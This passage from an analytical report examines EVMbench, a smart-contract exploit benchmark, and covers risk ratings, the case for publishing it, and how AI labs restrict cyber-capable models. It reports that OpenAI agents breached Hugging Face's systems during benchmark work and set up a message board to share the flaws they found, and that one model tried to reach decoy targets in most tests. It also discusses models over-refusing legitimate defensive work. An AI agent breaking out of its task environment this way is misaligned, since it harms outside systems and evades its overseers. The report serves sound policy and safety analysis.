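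OpenAI's release scores stop at GPT-5.3-Codex, so they provide no evidence about the step from High to Critical. CyScenarioBench shows the trend across that step more clearly. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six out of ten, and Astra solved nine.

### EVMbench as an early warning

A test that does not settle a model's risk rating could still alert evaluators that the model needs closer examination, much as OpenAI's canary thresholds do.

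Smart contracts are a good place to look for that alert because they are easier targets than defended networks, so an agent improving at attacks might succeed there first. Automatic grading also makes it practical to test every new model, including early versions still in training. Because EVMbench is public, outsiders can use it on models from any company, and a sudden rise in scores would give them grounds to question a low rating.

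The timing gives this idea some support. GPT-5.2, which made the largest jump in exploit score, came out about two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. If EVMbench had existed then, the jump would have been a reasonable cause for concern.

A warning from EVMbench would not have told OpenAI much it didn't already know, however. In the December card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI had already written, based on its existing tests, that it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Three successive models are also too few to show that skill with smart contracts regularly improves before other hacking skills. It might improve at the same time, or later if a company neglects the relevant programming languages.

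EVMbench could also cause false alarms. Paradigm hopes that AI companies will compete on the benchmark, and a company that trained its models heavily on contract code could raise their scores without making them better at attacking anything else. Evaluators would then see a sharp rise that was only weak evidence that the models had reached High or Critical. Scores could also rise misleadingly if models remember old audit reports, as Astra's behaviour on ExploitBench illustrates.

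The most serious objection is that EVMbench may not be useful as a warning for much longer. The best agent already earned most of the points in February, and an older model got nearly all of them with hints. Once most new models score close to 100%, the test can no longer show that one of them is unusually dangerous. CVE-Bench helped decide a rating in February and was retired by September.

EVMbench is therefore reasonable as an inexpensive first warning, provided that evaluators keep adding new flaws and respond to a high score by running harder tests rather than changing the rating. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorised ExploitBench, it similarly built a test set from more recent flaws.

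For owners of smart contracts, the more important warning may be that a rating below High doesn't mean they are safe. OpenAI designed its thresholds around attacks that cause severe harm, and stealing a few thousand dollars from a neglected contract falls far below that. GPT-5 was rated below High when it found two new flaws in live contracts during Xiao and colleagues' scan. A small project that wants to know whether AI agents threaten its deposits would learn more from tests on contracts than from OpenAI's rating.

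## Dual use: an open benchmark and restricted models

A small project can run such tests itself, because OpenAI published EVMbench's tasks, grading software and framework for anyone to use. But on 5 February, thirteen days before that release, OpenAI had begun limiting who could use its newest model for high-risk security work. Those limits apply to the agents best able to complete the benchmark's exercises in stealing funds from contracts.

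### The case for publishing the tasks

OpenAI says it released EVMbench to support research on measuring and managing AI's cyber capabilities, and describes the flaws as "historical and publicly documented". That description fits the contest flaws, since Code4rena had usually published the reports already. It fits the Tempo flaws less well because Tempo had not yet launched, though its developers could still change the code. The tasks also include new proof-of-concept programs, which OpenAI wrote where the auditors had supplied none. These programs are of little use to a thief unless a live contract still has the same flaw.

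The best-supported argument for publishing the tasks is that outsiders need them to check the results. Using them, Peng and colleagues got much lower exploit scores for OpenAI's models than OpenAI did, and OpenZeppelin disputed four entries in the answer key.

Defenders also use EVMbench. Nethermind and Cecuro have tested their auditing agents on it, and Paradigm built an agent from the benchmark's software. But nobody appears to have shown that this has made any contract safer.

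Anthropic's researchers faced a similar choice with SCONE-bench. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged the dual-use concern but argued that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently". They reasoned that publishing the benchmark would let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

Attackers clearly have a motive to build their own tools, given how much they steal from flawed contracts every year. It is less certain that they would have built equally good ones without help. A well-funded state group probably could, but a lone thief might not bother, and publishing the benchmark saves both some work.

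Dual use was a harder problem for SCONE-bench than for EVMbench. SCONE-bench uses contracts that thieves actually robbed, on copies of real blockchains, and its software lets developers use an agent to test a new contract before launch. An attacker could use the same feature on a contract that already holds money. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless released the software and dataset in May 2026, in the same post that explained why Anthropic was restricting its strongest model. Both companies therefore combined an open benchmark with a restricted model.

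*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also argues for building offensive AI, by analogy with penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems and then repair the weaknesses. The analogy works well for a developer who attacks a contract before launch, but it is weaker for a contract that nobody can repair, because a successful test attack then only confirms that depositors should withdraw their funds.

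### The risks of publishing them

An exploit task with an automatic grader can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This method works for hacking too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai had its model GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and the model then beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

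That evidence concerns training environments in general, not EVMbench. No public evidence shows that anyone has used EVMbench to train an attacker, and its 16 exploit tasks are probably too few to teach a model much. A company that can afford this kind of training can also build its own tasks, and the public DeFiHackLabs archive already contained working programs for hundreds of past attacks.

Tuning an agent's instructions is much cheaper than training a model, and Park and Gleason's experiment suggests that it can help a great deal, so it may be the more realistic worry. Tuning takes trial and error, which an automatic grader makes easier for anyone, including people building auditing tools and people planning thefts.

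There is stronger evidence that publishing a test makes it less reliable over time. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal set of newer flaws, on which the model scored far lower. The same concern applies to EVMbench, because most of its answers were online before the benchmark existed.

Keeping new tasks private would slow this ageing, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking them. OpenZeppelin could not have disputed the Tempo flaws if they had been in a private set. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the old tasks and let an independent laboratory hold the new ones, run them on request, and publish them once they were no longer needed.

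Running an exploit benchmark can also cause harm directly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym. Two OpenAI employees later said the agents had set up a message board to share the vulnerabilities they found, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems.

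OpenAI then built decoy targets into simulations of the same benchmark. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. EVMbench is safer because its agents work on a local blockchain without internet access. But anyone who downloads EVMbench is responsible for keeping the agents isolated, and OpenAI's own isolation had failed.

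On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right to publish EVMbench. Outsiders have already found problems with the scores and the answer key, while no known case yet supports the fear that it will train attackers. The case for publishing would be weaker if the benchmark had thousands of exploit tasks, or if its vulnerabilities still exposed people's deposits.

### How OpenAI limits its models

A benchmark is of little use to a thief without a capable agent, so OpenAI puts most of its restrictions on the models. Its announcement of EVMbench lists four:

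- **Safety training** teaches the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords.
- **Automated monitoring** looks for signs of misuse while people are using the model.
- **Trusted access** gives verified defenders abilities that other users do not get.
- **Enforcement** acts against misuse, with the help of intelligence about known attackers.

Trusted access exists because a request often looks the same whether the person making it is honest or not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to attack it. The problem is especially bad for smart contracts because their code is usually public. A request to check a live lending market could come from its developers, a worried depositor or a thief.

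Better filters alone are not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for advanced security work, 100 of them malicious, and its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. The filter blocks 90 requests from attackers and 495 from defenders, so about 85% of the blocked requests are honest. Knowing who is asking gives the company information that the text of the request does not contain.

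OpenAI has increasingly relied on this idea. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for approved users, and planned to extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to its general models, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, for work such as code review, finding vulnerabilities and checking repairs. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how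 often the models complete requests for the most advanced work:

| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here, because the model's training still leads it to refuse. These requests were deliberately high-risk, so the 1.5% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol refuses a developer's request to review an ordinary contract.

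To get either kind of access, applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes their accounts harder to steal. This is sensible, since a thief who took over a Red account would get access to the 95% model.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra first to a limited group of users, then to paying ChatGPT customers. According to Android Central, the launch version would review code and write fixes but would not create proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later.

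OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. In tests designed to manipulate the model into giving harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training alone would still let through about one such request in twelve, so OpenAI adds monitoring and enforcement. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially released its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers.

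At launch, the public version of Astra could be used for the kinds of work in EVMbench's detect and patch modes, but not its exploit mode. This restriction makes the open benchmark less useful, because an outsider who ran the exploit tasks on that version would mostly measure its refusals, and a low score would be weak evidence of what Astra could do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute could test Astra's attacking ability because it had a version without the cyber safeguards. Anyone can download EVMbench, but testing OpenAI's strongest models on its exploit tasks increasingly requires OpenAI's permission.

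### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic worried less about Mythos Preview's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and assemble them into a complete one. The restriction thus targeted the step at which every agent had failed in Peng and colleagues' tests on real incidents.

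The purpose was to let defenders repair as much as possible before other companies' models caught up, as Anthropic expected them to. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Limiting a model's release gives defenders a head start, which helps most when someone can fix a flaw before attackers find it. Limited release therefore suits browsers and operating systems, whose makers can send out fixes, better than smart contracts that nobody can upgrade.

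### When anyone can download the model

The head start lasted about five months. By early September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can no longer monitor its use, withdraw it or decide who gets access.

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, conclude that GLM-5.3 has strong exploit-building abilities like those of Mythos Preview and lacks meaningful safeguards. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly five, so the two models performed about equally well on that test. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to become widely available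 in six to twelve months, but the first one arrived in less than four months.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn about a free competitor, but two government bodies have also found that open models are close behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks. It found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

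GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had led EVMbench's detect and exploit modes in February. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI's short tasks cover general hacking skills, so open models may be further behind on smart contracts. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, found 30.0% of EVMbench's flaws, compared with 45.6% for Opus 4.6. But if the gap on smart contracts is roughly similar to the gap on AISI's tasks, restricting a closed model protects contract owners for months rather than years.

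Developers of open models can still take precautions before they publish the weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners about two weeks before publishing its weights. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quote governance researcher Gabriel Wagner, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks is little time to fix anything, however, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

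Another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to change what its model learned. It removed cyberattack material from the text and the practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. These are the results on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

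| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The most likely explanation is that much of the skill comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Yukseloglu's experience also suggests this, since models became good at smart contracts with less specialist data than Paradigm had expected.

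Still, the removal may have achieved what Moonshot intended. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). K3.1 Pro scored lower on this test than DeepSeek's open model, which it would have beaten without the removal. The removal keeps this release from making matters worse, but it does not affect the models already available.

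It is unclear how much harm those models do. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

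### The complaint from honest auditors

Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Their complaint is easy to understand for smart contracts, where the surest way to confirm a suspected flaw is to exploit it in a sandbox. If a model will review code but not demonstrate an attack, its user still has to confirm the suspected flaws, which is the slowest part of the work.

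In its account of how it is strengthening cyber resilience, OpenAI acknowledges that no system can completely prevent misuse without "severely impacting defensive uses". It also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI loosens the limits for people it has verified. After researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, OpenAI trained its successor to complete far more of them. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Anthropic takes a similar approach. Cheng and colleagues say its Cyber Verification Program lets the company block suspicious activity more aggressively without cutting off people securing their own software.

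These replies are convincing for an established security firm, but less so for much of the crypto industry, where honest people often work under pseudonyms. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by one of the flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agents found, and the researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of the other contract. Identity checks would shut out people like these unless they gave up their anonymity. Small projects, which Yukseloglu considers the most exposed to AI attackers, are also among the least likely to have a security team that can apply.

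Governments could add further limits. In October, China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. An agent that audits contracts is such a tool, so the final wording will determine whether the rules also affect defensive products.

An auditor who cannot or will not register can use an open-weight model instead. AISI notes that users can run these models without sending data back to the developer, which matters to a team whose contract is still secret. They are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. A stronger closed model may refuse to demonstrate a flaw to an unregistered auditor, but open-weight models are somewhat weaker and thieves can use them just as freely.
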